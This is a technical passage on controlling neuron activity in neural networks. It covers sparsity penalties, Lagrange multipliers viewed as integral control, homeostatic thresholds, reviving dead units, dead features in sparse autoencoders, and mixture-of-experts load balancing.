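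The KL penalty has a target above zero. It comes from work on sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input through a hidden layer with little activity. DebuggerCafe's *Sparse Autoencoders using KL Divergence with PyTorch* gives the usual form, in which the loss gains a coefficient times the sum over units of

KL(ρ‖ρ̂) = ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂)).

Here ρ̂ is the unit's average output over the data and ρ is the target, which Bunescu's lecture on autoencoders sets to 0.05. The expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when ρ̂ equals ρ and positive otherwise. With a target of 0.05, it is 0.09 for an average output of 0.2 and 0.04 for an average of 0.01. Its slope is much steeper below the target, about −4.0 at 0.01 compared with 0.9 at 0.2, so the penalty pushes a nearly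 silent unit toward the target more strongly than a moderately overactive one.

The formula needs averages between 0 and 1, so it suits units with bounded outputs better than ReLUs. It also regulates a unit's average output rather than its firing rate. Gradient descent can't regulate the firing rate directly because that rate is a count of the inputs that activate the unit. A very small change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

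### Why a penalty misses its target

Suppose that the task loss for a single unit is lowest at an activity of 8, and a penalty has a target of 5. The total loss is

½(r − 8)² + (λ/2)(r − 5)².

At the minimum the two gradients cancel, so (r − 8) + λ(r − 5) = 0 and

r = (8 + 5λ)/(1 + λ).

The activity is 6.5 for λ = 1 and 5.3 for λ = 9, and no finite λ brings it to the target of 5. The correction vanishes at the target, as in proportional control with gain λ, so a steady-state error of 3/(1 + λ) remains.

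The result also depends on how steep the task loss is. If it is ten times as steep, λ = 1 gives r = 85/11 ≈ 7.7 instead of 6.5. The same coefficient can therefore produce different activity in different units, or in the same unit at different stages of training.

An L1 penalty can bring the activity exactly to the target, but only for one task. In this example, r = 8 − λ, so λ = 3 gives the target activity of 5. If the task's preferred activity then rises from 8 to 10, r rises to 7, just as it would after a one-off correction.

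Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a general argument against fixed penalties when a model has to meet a definite requirement. They argue that a coefficient sets a trade-off rather than a level, and that finding one that gives the required level can take many full training runs. In one experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. Of 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average between roughly 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 per cent or more.

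The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a coefficient in the gap. For some problems, though, no suitable coefficient exists. One of their examples is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x within a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the solution is x = π/6. If a penalty c sin x replaces the limit, the minimum is at π/2 for every c below 1 and at 0 for every c above 1, so no value of c gives the solution.

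### Adjusting the penalty until the target is met

Training can instead change the coefficient as it goes. To hold r at 5, replace the squared penalty with μ(r − 5) and update μ after each step:

μ ← μ + η(r − 5).

The coefficient μ is called a Lagrange multiplier, and it rises while the activity is above 5. If the weights settle between updates, the activity is r = 8 − μ. Starting from μ = 0 with η = 0.5, the multiplier rises to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, while the activity falls from 8 to 6.5, 5.75 and 5.375. With further updates, μ approaches 3 and r approaches 5. If the task's preferred activity then rises to 10, μ rises to 5 and the activity returns to its target.

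This is integral control, with μ as the accumulated correction. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, make this connection for agents that learn by trial and error while keeping some quantity below a limit. Two later papers, *A Unified Control-Theoretic Framework for Saddle-Point Dynamics in Constrained Optimization* (2026) and *SPPID* (2026), analyse multipliers with proportional, integral and derivative terms. In both, the constraint holds only if the integral gain is positive, while the other two gains can be zero. An ordinary fixed penalty has an integral gain of zero, so its coefficient stays at its starting value.

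Ramirez and colleagues ran the multiplier on their classification task with the same grid of 20 values, this time as step sizes η. Fifteen of them reached the 70 per cent target. The five smallest failed because the multiplier grew too slowly to reach the target before training ended. At the target, the classifier was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that came closest. The multiplier was much easier to tune because its step size affects how quickly training reaches the required level, whereas a fixed penalty's coefficient determines the level itself.

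If a constraint only sets an upper limit, the algorithm keeps the multiplier at or above zero, so it can push activity down but never up. If the weights cannot satisfy the constraint at all, the error never disappears and the multiplier grows without limit, which control engineers call wind-up. Ramirez and colleagues regard this growth as a useful warning, while *SPPID* includes a controller that guards against it.

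Wind-up can easily happen with ReLUs. Suppose the constraint requires a minimum average output and the unit is dead, meaning that no input in the data activates it. The gradient through the unit is then zero, so even a very large multiplier cannot change its weights.

### Normalization

A normalization layer fixes activity statistics directly. It takes a unit's pre-activation x, the weighted sum before the ReLU, and computes

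x̂ = γ (x − mean)/√(variance + ε) + δ,

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Batch normalization (BatchNorm) takes the mean and variance over the examples in a batch. Layer normalization (LayerNorm) takes them over the units in a layer, separately for each example. Training learns the scale γ and the shift δ.

Without γ and δ, the task gradient cannot trade the constraint off against the loss, because the layer removes whatever mean the weights produce. It does this without feedback. It measures the signal before correcting it, subtracts the mean it has found and never checks the result. Each training batch is a new calculation, so no correction carries over from one batch to the next. (After training, BatchNorm uses stored averages instead.)

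But a fixed mean and variance do not determine the firing rate. If a unit's pre-activations on four inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 10, it fires on all four. BatchNorm turns them into about −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70, so the unit fires on only one. The rate would be 50 per cent if the values were spread symmetrically around their mean. A learned shift δ can also undo the centering. With δ = 1, all four values are positive and the unit again fires on every input.

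LayerNorm constrains individual units even less. For each example, it subtracts the layer's mean activation, so a unit that is always more active than its neighbours can stay above zero on every input.

### A threshold with its own feedback rule

Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, control the firing rate itself. They studied networks that learn a long series of tasks, which often become worse at learning new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. In such networks, many ReLUs stop firing, while others fire on nearly every input and so act as plain linear functions. The researchers gave every unit an offset β, starting at zero, and applied four steps on each training batch:

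1. Add the offset to the pre-activation: x̃ = x + β. A higher offset has the same effect as a lower threshold.
2. Measure the firing rate ρ, the fraction of the batch on which x̃ is positive.
3. Update a running average of the rate: ρ̄ ← 0.99ρ̄ + 0.01ρ.
4. If ρ̄ is below the target band, raise β by 0.001. If it is above the band, lower β by 0.001. Otherwise leave β alone.

Gradient descent treats the offset β as a constant. The rule that adjusts β needs no derivative, so it can use a count of active inputs and keep raising the offset of a unit that receives no gradient. The offsets stay fixed after training.

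The offset is the sum of all past corrections and keeps its value while the rate is inside the band, so this is a form of integral control. Unlike in the textbook form, every correction has the same size. A unit whose pre-activations are normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1 fires on 16 per cent of inputs and needs an offset of about 0.975 to reach 49 per cent. With corrections of 0.001, that takes at least 975 batches, and the offset moves no faster at the start than near the end.

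The corrections also stop at the edge of the band, so a unit that used to fire too often can remain near the upper limit. With a band of 5 to 95 per cent, the researchers saw rates pile up at 95 per cent in early layers. Their narrowest band was 49 to 51 per cent, which they treat as a single target of 50 per cent. They chose this target because an on–off signal can carry the most information when it is on half the time. They recommend a normalization layer just before the offset, partly because the learned bias of the preceding layer can otherwise work against the offset.

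In a network with 11.2 million trainable parameters, the mechanism stored only 7,808 extra numbers, two for each regulated unit. Accuracy changed by at most 0.31 percentage points across a 300-fold range of step sizes.

### What the rule changed in practice

In the first benchmark, continual ImageNet, a small image-recognition network learned 2,000 tasks in sequence, each requiring it to distinguish two randomly chosen image classes. The tasks are equally hard on average, so falling accuracy indicates a loss of plasticity. Robine and colleagues recorded firing rates throughout and averaged accuracy over the last 100 tasks. In the table, weight decay is an L2 penalty on the weights, which does not measure activity.

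| Training method | Firing rates | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | most units fall towards 0% | 79.0 |
| Resetting dormant units (ReDO) | few near 0%; many at 75–95% | 81.7 |
| Pulling weights towards their initial values | up to about 80%; some near 0% | 87.2 |
| Shrinking weights and adding noise | up to about 75%; many near 0% | 88.3 |
| Resetting little-used units (continual backpropagation) | many near 100% early, more balanced later | 88.8 |
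| BatchNorm and weight decay | no extremes | 88.8 |
| The same, with a 50% threshold target | close to 50% | 89.8 |
| LayerNorm without learned scale or shift, and weight decay | spread from 0 to 100% | 91.2 |

BatchNorm and weight decay accounted for nearly ten points of the improvement over ordinary training, and the threshold rule added about one more. Weight decay alone reached 88.6 per cent, even though it has no target for activity.

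The extra point is small but well supported. Accuracy under BatchNorm and weight decay ranged from 87.7 to 90.0 per cent across ten runs, mainly because some pairs of classes are harder to tell apart than others. The researchers used the same ten sequences of tasks for every method, so they could compare methods sequence by sequence. Compared this way, the 50 per cent target improved accuracy by 0.99 points, with a standard error of 0.05. The gain also grew steadily as the band narrowed, from 0.01 points for a band of 5 to 95 per cent to 0.26 for 20 to 80 and 0.72 for 40 to 60, which is good evidence that controlling the rate caused the improvement.

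Balanced firing does not always mean better learning. Shrinking the weights and adding noise left many units almost silent but did far better than ReDO, which nearly eliminated silent units. The best network had firing rates spread over the entire range, and adding the 50 per cent rule to it lowered accuracy by 0.53 points. Adding the rule to BatchNorm without a learned scale or shift, which already kept rates near 50 per cent, raised accuracy by 0.19 points.

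The second benchmark, class-incremental CIFAR-100, starts with five classes and adds five at a time until there are 100. Because the task becomes harder as classes accumulate, the researchers compared the continually trained network with a new one trained from scratch at each stage. Over the last stages, the continually trained network averaged 74.4 per cent accuracy and the new networks 76.6. Many units in the continually trained network had become inactive. With the threshold rule, that network reached 77.1 per cent for the widest band and 78.0 for the 50 per cent target, both higher than the new networks. The original network already had BatchNorm and weight decay, so the 3.6-point gain at the 50 per cent target is due to the rule.

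The rule does more than rescue dead units. It also raised accuracy on the same benchmark from 75.5 to 77.9 per cent in networks of leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope below zero and so still receive a gradient when they are off.

The evidence from Atari games is weaker. The researchers tested Rainbow DQN, an agent that learns by playing, in six games with five runs per version. Almost all units in the original agent fired at very low rates. LayerNorm raised the rates somewhat, and the threshold rule brought most units in the hidden layers close to 50 per cent. The agent with both LayerNorm and the threshold rule had the best score in four games and tied for the best in two, but in no game was its lead over LayerNorm alone as large as twice the lead's standard error. In *Demon Attack*, it scored 55.9 times the gap between a random player and a human (standard error 1.1), against 47.8 (standard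 error 4.5) with LayerNorm alone. The researchers left the rule out of the part of the network that estimates the value of a situation, because the agent did better without it there.

### Thresholds modelled on homeostatic plasticity

Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, takes a similar rule explicitly from neuroscience. Grokking is a delay in learning, in which a network fits its training examples early but works on new ones only much later. After each batch, Leon's rule changes a unit's threshold θ by

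θ ← θ + 0.01(ρ − 0.12),

where ρ is again the unit's firing rate on the batch, and keeps θ between −2 and 2. This is integral control of the ordinary kind, with corrections proportional to the error and a limit on the actuator.

Leon tested the rule together with six other mechanisms, switching them on and off one or two at a time, with 20 runs for each combination and the same random seeds. In one task, the network received 40 inputs of +1 or −1 and had to output the product of the first three. With every mechanism off, it reached perfect test accuracy after an average of 137 epochs (passes through the training data). The homeostatic threshold alone cut this to 69. Structural plasticity, which keeps only the strongest 35 per cent of connections, cut it to 43, and the two together cut it to 22. These averages include only runs that reached perfect accuracy.

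The other task was to classify points from four noisy clusters, with some training labels deliberately wrong. Without any of the mechanisms, the network memorized its training examples but did not generalize within 5,000 steps. With the homeostatic threshold alone, it reached perfect test accuracy after 2,571 steps. In a fully connected network, no combination of mechanisms succeeded without the threshold. But when structural plasticity removed 65 per cent of the connections, all 12 combinations without the threshold reached 90 per cent test accuracy, and seven reached 100 per cent.

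The matched runs show that switching on the threshold rule changes how a network learns, but not that the improvement depends on holding each unit at 12 per cent. Leon tried no other target and did not compare the rule with an ordinary activity penalty, a normalization layer or a fixed change of threshold. In the 15 best combinations on the first task, an average of 71 per cent of the hidden units were dead, so most units were far from the target. The limit on θ may be part of the reason. A silent unit's threshold falls by 0.0012 per batch and would reach the limit of −2 after about 52 of the 300 epochs, after which the rule cannot lower it further.

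Units in spiking networks emit discrete pulses over a series of time steps, which makes them more like real neurons. *Plug-and-Play Homeostatic Spark* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that regulates these networks one layer at a time. It compares the logarithm of each layer's firing rate with the average over all layers, then raises the thresholds of overactive layers and lowers those of underactive ones. Corrections partly spread to neighbouring layers and decay towards a baseline. The researchers say the layers settle where their deviations from the average vanish, but the decay makes the controller a leaky integrator, which generally leaves some error.

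Comparing layers cannot set the overall level of activity, because the result is the same if every layer doubles its rate. A slower loop therefore adjusts all the thresholds once per epoch. It raises them when activity is high and the validation loss has stopped improving, and lowers them when activity is low and the validation loss is still falling. This avoids having to choose a target rate, but it lets the validation data influence training.

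In tests with two network designs, two training methods and two image datasets, the controller raised accuracy after 50 epochs in all 48 reported comparisons, by 0.30 to 2.35 percentage points. Removing either the decay or the spread between layers reduced the gain. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and they did not test the slower loop separately. They had also multiplied all thresholds by fixed factors from 0.1 to 2 and found that training is fastest within a certain range of thresholds. They did not compare the controller with the best of those fixed settings, so the gain could come from a better average threshold rather than from the feedback.

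## Dead units and how they are revived

A threshold rule can keep units from falling silent, but ordinary networks train without one, and some of their units go silent and never recover. Researchers revive these units either by giving them new random weights or by adding a term to the loss that supplies a gradient. In some networks, finding and removing the cause of the silence works better.

### Dead, dormant, rarely active and always on

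A dead unit is one that never fires on the data examined, so the number of dead units depends on how much data is examined. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) counts the units that never fire on an evaluation set. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) flags units as dead during training, typically after 10 million tokens without firing. Suppose a unit fires at random about once in 5 million tokens. The chance that it never fires in 10 million tokens is e⁻², or 14 per cent, but in a test of 100,000 tokens the chance is 98 per cent.

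A dormant unit has a low average output compared with the rest of its layer. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give unit i the score

s_i = (average of |h_i| over inputs) / (the same average, taken over all units in the layer)

and call the unit dormant if s_i ≤ τ. With τ = 0, dormant means dead, but they usually set τ to 0.1. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, instead count rarely active units, which fire less than 1 per cent of the time. An always-on unit fires on every input.

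These measures can disagree, as in this invented layer of four units:

| Unit | Fires on | Output when firing | Average output | Score | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% of inputs | 200 | 1 | 0.99 | rarely active |
| B | all inputs | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | dormant, always on |
| C | no inputs | – | 0 | 0 | dead, dormant, rarely active |
| D | 50% of inputs | 6 | 3 | 2.96 | none of these |

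A rule that resets dormant units would replace only unit B. A rule that resets rarely active units would instead replace only unit A, which may well be valuable because it responds strongly to something uncommon. The scores are also relative, so none would change if every unit in the layer fell to a tenth of its output.

*Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for learning agents, includes another common measure, the fraction of units active on a given input. This fraction can hide dead units. In a layer of 100 units, it is 1 per cent both when each unit responds to a different hundredth of the inputs and when one unit is always on and the other 99 are dead.

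He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a unit should count as silent only if its gradient is zero as well as its output. A ReLU unit that is below its threshold on every input in a dataset has zero output and zero gradient on that data, so the extra condition matters more for other activation functions. A tanh unit, for example, outputs zero when its pre-activation is zero, but its slope there is 1, so it can still learn.

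### Why a dead unit stays dead

For a ReLU unit with output h = max(0, w·x + b), the gradient on one input is

∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂h) x if w·x + b > 0, and 0 otherwise.

The gradient for the bias b is the same expression without the factor x. A dead unit has a pre-activation below zero on every input, so both gradients are always zero and gradient descent on the loss does not change its weights or bias.

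An activity penalty changes ∂L/∂h, but this has no effect while the unit's slope is zero. For example, a unit with w = 1, b = −3 and inputs between 0 and 2 has a pre-activation between −3 and −1, where its slope is zero. Making the penalty a thousand times stronger would not help, but raising b by slightly more than 1 would revive the unit.

Weight decay still changes a dead unit's weights because it acts on them directly. But if it shrinks w and b by the same factor, it brings the pre-activation closer to zero without changing its sign. After both shrink by 1 per cent, the unit in the example has w = 0.99 and b = −2.97, and its pre-activation still never rises above −0.99.

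Farias and Jozefiak (2024), in *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning*, prove that weight decay can fail even for a ReLU unit that starts out active. Their unit has to learn the output of a target ReLU whose weights point the opposite way, with a bias that ensures the two are never active on the same input. The learning unit gets no gradient when the target is active, and when the learning unit itself is active, the gradient pushes its output down because the correct output is zero. For small enough step sizes and weight decay penalties, its average loss always stays above that of a unit that outputs zero everywhere.

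This is a worst case because the target depends on the unit's starting weights. However, a unit that has learned one task may start the next from a similarly bad position. Farias and Jozefiak also analyse an idealized reset, which gives the unit new random weights whenever its true average output falls below a small limit. With this reset, the expected average loss tends to zero if the target's bias is not too negative.

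A dead unit in a deep network could come back as earlier layers change its inputs, but this seems to be uncommon. Sokar and colleagues found that in agents learning to play Atari games, the units dormant at each stage overlapped more and more with those dormant earlier. Removing dormant units during training did not hurt performance. In an agent controlling video quality, He and Liu also found that dormant units rarely recovered.

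Some designs restore the gradient to dead units. With layer normalization, a dead unit's pre-activation still affects the layer's mean and variance, so a gradient can reach its weights through the other units. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a way to revive dormant ReLUs. Another such design is an activation function that outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so one of the two is active whenever x is not zero.

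A homeostatic regulator can revive a silent unit only if zero activity triggers a correction that can raise activity. A penalty on a dead ReLU produces no correction, and neither does the sliding-threshold model of Hebbian learning when a unit is silent.

A silenced neuron, by contrast, is still pushed to become more excitable, because in the standard account the fall in calcium triggers that change. The threshold rule of Robine and colleagues also works at zero activity.

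### What makes units go dormant

Changing targets are a major cause of dormant units. Sokar and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled images. With fixed labels, the share of dormant units fell during training. When the researchers shuffled the labels periodically, the share rose, with a jump at each shuffle. A game-playing agent also has changing targets, because it learns from its own changing estimates of future reward. Dormancy still increased when the agent learned from a fixed dataset, but decreased when the researchers fixed the targets as well.

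Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents*, saw the same difference on CIFAR-10 when they shuffled labels every 20 epochs. They reduced dormancy with a layer that divides its outputs into groups and makes each group sum to 1, so the outputs in a group can't all be zero.

Game-playing agents also develop more dormant units when they take more gradient steps per move. When Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of an agent's layers, the percentage of dormant units stayed about the same.

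### Resetting units

A reset gives a unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. This erases whatever the unit had learned to detect, along with its contribution to later layers. At first, the reset unit has no effect on the network's output. Its outgoing weights still receive a gradient, because that gradient depends on the unit's output. Once the outgoing weights move away from zero, the incoming weights can learn too.

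ReDo, the method of Sokar and colleagues, works as follows:

1. At fixed intervals, compute every unit's dormancy score on a batch of data.
2. Select the units with scores of at most τ.
3. Draw new incoming weights for them from the distribution used at the start of training.
4. Set their outgoing weights to zero.

If τ is zero, ReDo resets only units that contribute nothing, so the network's output doesn't change. At the usual value of 0.1, the reset also removes some weak contributions. In tests on 17 Atari games, ReDo performed better than weight decay and better than periodically resetting a whole layer. Performance collapsed when the researchers reset random units or the most active ones instead, which shows that ReDo's benefit depends on which units it resets.

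Continual backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues, reinitializes a tiny proportion of less-used units on each step. It ranks units by utility, a running average that combines a unit's activity with the size of its weights. The reset rate is fixed in advance, so the method keeps replacing the lowest-ranked units even if none is dead, and can destroy a unit still useful to the network.

In Dohare and colleagues' version of continual ImageNet, ordinary training reached 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks but did little or no better than a linear network by the 2,000th. Continual backpropagation kept its accuracy and was the best method they tested. They conclude that sustained learning needs a random component that gradient descent lacks. Their results partly contradict this, because an L2 penalty on the weights, which adds no randomness, kept improving accuracy over at least 5,000 tasks.

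Self-normalized resets (SNR), from Farias and Jozefiak, compare each unit with its own history. The algorithm counts how many examples have passed since the unit last fired and estimates how often it normally fires. It resets the unit when such a long silence would have a probability of at most η. If a unit normally fires on a fraction p of examples, it stays silent for a examples in a row with probability (1 − p)^a, so the limit is

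a = ln η / ln(1 − p).

With η = 0.01, the limit is about 7 examples for a unit that fires half the time and about 460 for one that fires on 1 per cent of examples. A single limit of 100 for both would be much too slow to detect the death of the busy unit, and often too short for the rarely active one, which has a 37 per cent chance of staying silent for any given 100 examples. SNR also resets some healthy units by mistake, because each pause in a healthy unit's firing has a probability of about η of exceeding its limit.

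Farias and Jozefiak compared the methods on several sequences of tasks. The table gives average results near the end of each sequence. In the random-label tasks, a network memorizes arbitrary labels for handwritten digits. In the Shakespeare tasks, it learns text from *The Tempest* with the vocabulary reshuffled for each task.

| Method | Random labels, accuracy (%) | ImageNet, convolutional network, accuracy (%) | ImageNet, transformer, accuracy (%) | Shakespeare, transformer, loss |
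|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11 | 78 | 64 | 3.01 |
| ReDo | 72 | 87 | 64 | 2.81 |
| Continual backpropagation | 95 | 84 | 70 | 2.94 |
| SNR | 97 | 89 | 66 | 3.02 |
| L2 penalty on weights | 80 | 83 | 81 | 0.31 |
| SNR and L2 penalty on attention weights only | – | – | 93 | 0.09 |

SNR did best on the first two problems, but in the transformers resets alone helped little or not at all. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, has no ReLU units to reset. Its weights kept growing, and penalizing them helped most. On the Shakespeare tasks, penalizing only the attention weights brought the loss to 0.11 without any resets. Adding SNR lowered it to 0.09, a difference within the variation between runs.

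Resets may matter more in larger transformers. When Farias and Jozefiak made the Shakespeare network 16 times larger, the share of inactive units under the L2 penalty rose from 0.06 to 32.9 per cent. With SNR, almost no units were inactive, and the loss near the end was 0.33 instead of 0.41. These figures are averages of only four runs, and even the larger network was tiny by current standards.

Farias and Jozefiak also report that SNR is much less sensitive to its setting, η, than competing methods are to theirs. The comparison is not quite fair, because they varied η only over the range of values that had worked best in different experiments, but increased the other methods' settings tenfold.

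### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

Researchers now use sparse autoencoders to interpret other networks. They record a network's internal activations x and train the autoencoder to rebuild each x from a few active units, called features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable concept. A common version computes

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)), x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖².

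A feature dies if its pre-activation is below zero on every input, or if it is sometimes positive but never among the k largest. In both cases the feature receives no gradient, and the autoencoder has one fewer feature to represent concepts.

Resampling periodically gives dead features new weights that point towards inputs the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Ghost gradients compute a separate reconstruction from the dead features and send its gradient back to them. The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, known as AuxK, builds on the same idea. Let e = x − x̂ be the error left by the live features, and let z_dead contain only the dead features with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. The training loss becomes

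‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖², where ê = W_dec z_dead and α is typically 1/32.

This trains the dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss, and adds about 10 per cent to the computation. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies a similar loss to features that are underused but not yet dead. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts AuxK to models in which features from several layers compete for the same k places.

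Death rates still vary widely. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, report that 0.0 per cent of features were dead in autoencoders with 65,536 features trained on Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They used AuxK and started b near the centre of the activations, so the result does not show which prevented the deaths. In a separate test, 77.4 per cent of features were dead. Tripling the number of features raised the share to 89.4 per cent, so the larger autoencoder had only about 40 per cent more live features.

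### A constant offset that kills features

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked why the same kind of autoencoder has almost no dead features on GPT-2, an early language model, while 72 per cent of its features are dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They found that most of the dead features were dead before training began.

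In some networks, a few dimensions of x have large values that hardly change from input to input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets about +10 from it on every input and always fires, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 and never fires.

To generalize this, let μ be the vector of mean activations and σ the vector of standard deviations. At the start of training, b and b_enc are zero, so the pre-activation of feature i is

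w_i·x = w_i·μ + w_i·(x − μ).

The first term is a constant shift, and the second is the signal, which depends on the input. The starting weights form a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions, so the shift is roughly normal across features with standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d, and the signal typically has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d.

A feature survives the ReLU if at least one of N test inputs lifts it above zero. Among 100,000 normally distributed values, the largest is typically about C = 4.26 standard deviations above the mean. A feature is therefore dead if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shift gives the expected share of dead features,

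P = Φ(−C/γ), with γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

For γ = 1, this gives Φ(−4.26), or 0.001 per cent, which is less than one feature in an autoencoder with 8,192. For γ = 15, it gives Φ(−0.284), or 39 per cent. The share approaches 50 per cent as γ grows, because half of all random weight vectors point away from μ.

The TopK step kills many more, because the features with the largest shifts make the top k on almost every input. The share of features that never make the top k is approximately Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) for n features. With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is 2.42. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, for which the formula gives 98 per cent, and 98 per cent of the features were dead at the start. The formula is less accurate for ESM3, another protein model, where γ is about 8 in the middle layer. It gives 97 per cent there,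 but the researchers observed 83 per cent.

They tested the prediction on 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Without any fitted parameters, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead features was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. Layers of the same model are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 454 separate models would be, but the relationship also held within model families. In artificial data, they varied μ and σ separately, and the death rate followed the ratio of the two each time.

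The formula tends to overestimate how many features die under ReLU when activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution. In one layer of ESM3, the largest signals were typically 8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution, which was enough to activate some features that the formula counts as dead.

### Two routes to recovery

Some features that are dead at the start recover during training. Simon and colleagues used artificial data to follow the two kinds of dead feature separately.

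Features that lose the TopK competition recover fairly quickly. The winning features grow until they reproduce μ, and then their activations shrink, which lets others into the top k. At γ = 20, this took about 200,000 training steps. But as the winners shrink, some features fall below zero and die by ReLU. There was one such death for every two recoveries at γ = 20, and about one for every recovery at γ = 30 or more.

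Features below zero on every input can recover only if b changes, because their own weights receive no gradient. As b approaches μ, subtracting it from x removes the offset. With b frozen, these features never recovered. For γ up to 5, b reached 99 per cent of μ within about 200,000 steps. At γ = 20, it reached only about 90 per cent after 2 million steps, and at γ = 30 or more, only 50 to 70 per cent.

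The bias b moves slowly because the live features learn the offset μ first. Their weights multiply large inputs, so small weight changes can reproduce μ, whereas b itself has to move the whole distance to μ. Once the live features reproduce μ, little reconstruction error remains to move b. In AlphaFold3, ESM3 and an image generator, b had covered less than 0.3 per cent of the distance after 100,000 steps.

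AuxK does not speed this up. It applies a ReLU to the dead features before using them, so features below zero still get no gradient. It helps mainly by keeping features that are still positive from falling below zero while the winners shrink. At high γ, however, most dead features were below zero from the start.

### Removing the offset

The simplest remedy is to set b to the centre of the activations before training. This removes the shift from every feature at once. Simon and colleagues call it mean-centering, although they usually use the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the data) because it works better on some models. At the start of training, the share of dead features fell from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent on AlphaFold3 and from 83 per cent to almost none on ESM3.

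In the middle layer of ESM3, about 75 per cent of autoencoder features were dead at the end of ordinary training, and about 25 per cent with AuxK. With mean-centring, the share stayed near zero. A centred autoencoder with 2,048 features also captured more biological concepts than an uncentred one with 8,192 (100 of 187, compared with 73).

Removing a constant disturbance can work better than pushing harder against it. AuxK pushes dead features towards use but leaves the offset in place. Ordinary training of b corrects the offset gradually, which resembles slow integral control, whereas mean-centering applies the full correction at the start.

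Subtracting the mean input once, like any one-off correction, works only if the disturbance stays the same. This is a safe assumption for a sparse autoencoder, because the network it interprets is no longer changing. In a network that is still learning, the mean of a layer's inputs can drift, so a single subtraction would become outdated.

Some researchers already start b at the centre, and *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) describes the geometric median as best practice. Others skip this step, and it was unclear when it mattered until the work of Simon and colleagues. It makes little difference at low γ, as in GPT-2.

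Mean-centering also fails when the offset is not the main problem. In Evo1, a model of DNA, 73 per cent of features were still dead after centering at the start of training, and about 58 per cent were dead at the end. Four of the 4,096 principal directions in Evo1's activations contain 99 per cent of the variance, so only features aligned with those directions can reach the top k. When Simon and colleagues rescaled the activations so that every direction had the same variance, no dead features remained.

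## Balancing the load between experts

An expert that never scores in the top k gets no gradient, like a feature that is never selected in a TopK sparse autoencoder. An overloaded expert delays the rest of the network. Engineers correct both problems with a penalty in the loss or a routing bias, which is a number that a separate rule adds to each expert's score.

### What imbalance costs

If a batch has T tokens and each goes to k of a layer's E experts, an equal share is n̄ = Tk/E tokens. The usual measure of imbalance is the busiest expert's excess load divided by the equal share,

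MaxVio = (max n_i − n̄)/n̄,

where n_i is the load of expert i. It is 0 at perfect balance and E/k − 1 when one expert receives every token. With 64 experts and 8 per token, the maximum is 7.

Large models spread their experts over many processors, and a layer cannot finish before its busiest processor does. If each processor held one expert and took time proportional to its load, a MaxVio of 1 would double the layer's time and leave the average processor idle for half of it. In practice, processors often hold several experts, which evens out some of the difference. Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 896 routed experts per layer and runs 16 of them on each token, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026). Dividing the 896 experts evenly over 32 processors would put 28 on each.

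Imbalance also wastes parameters. In *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Han and Zhong (2025) give training all experts thoroughly as a reason for balancing, along with using expensive processors efficiently. In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) trained a model with 64 experts per layer and no balancing. By the end, 16 per cent of the experts received less than a hundredth of an equal share, and 45 per cent received less than a quarter. However, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) point out in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* that equal load alone does not make experts perform well.

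### The balancing loss

The older remedy adds a term to the training loss:

L_bal = αE Σ f_i P_i.

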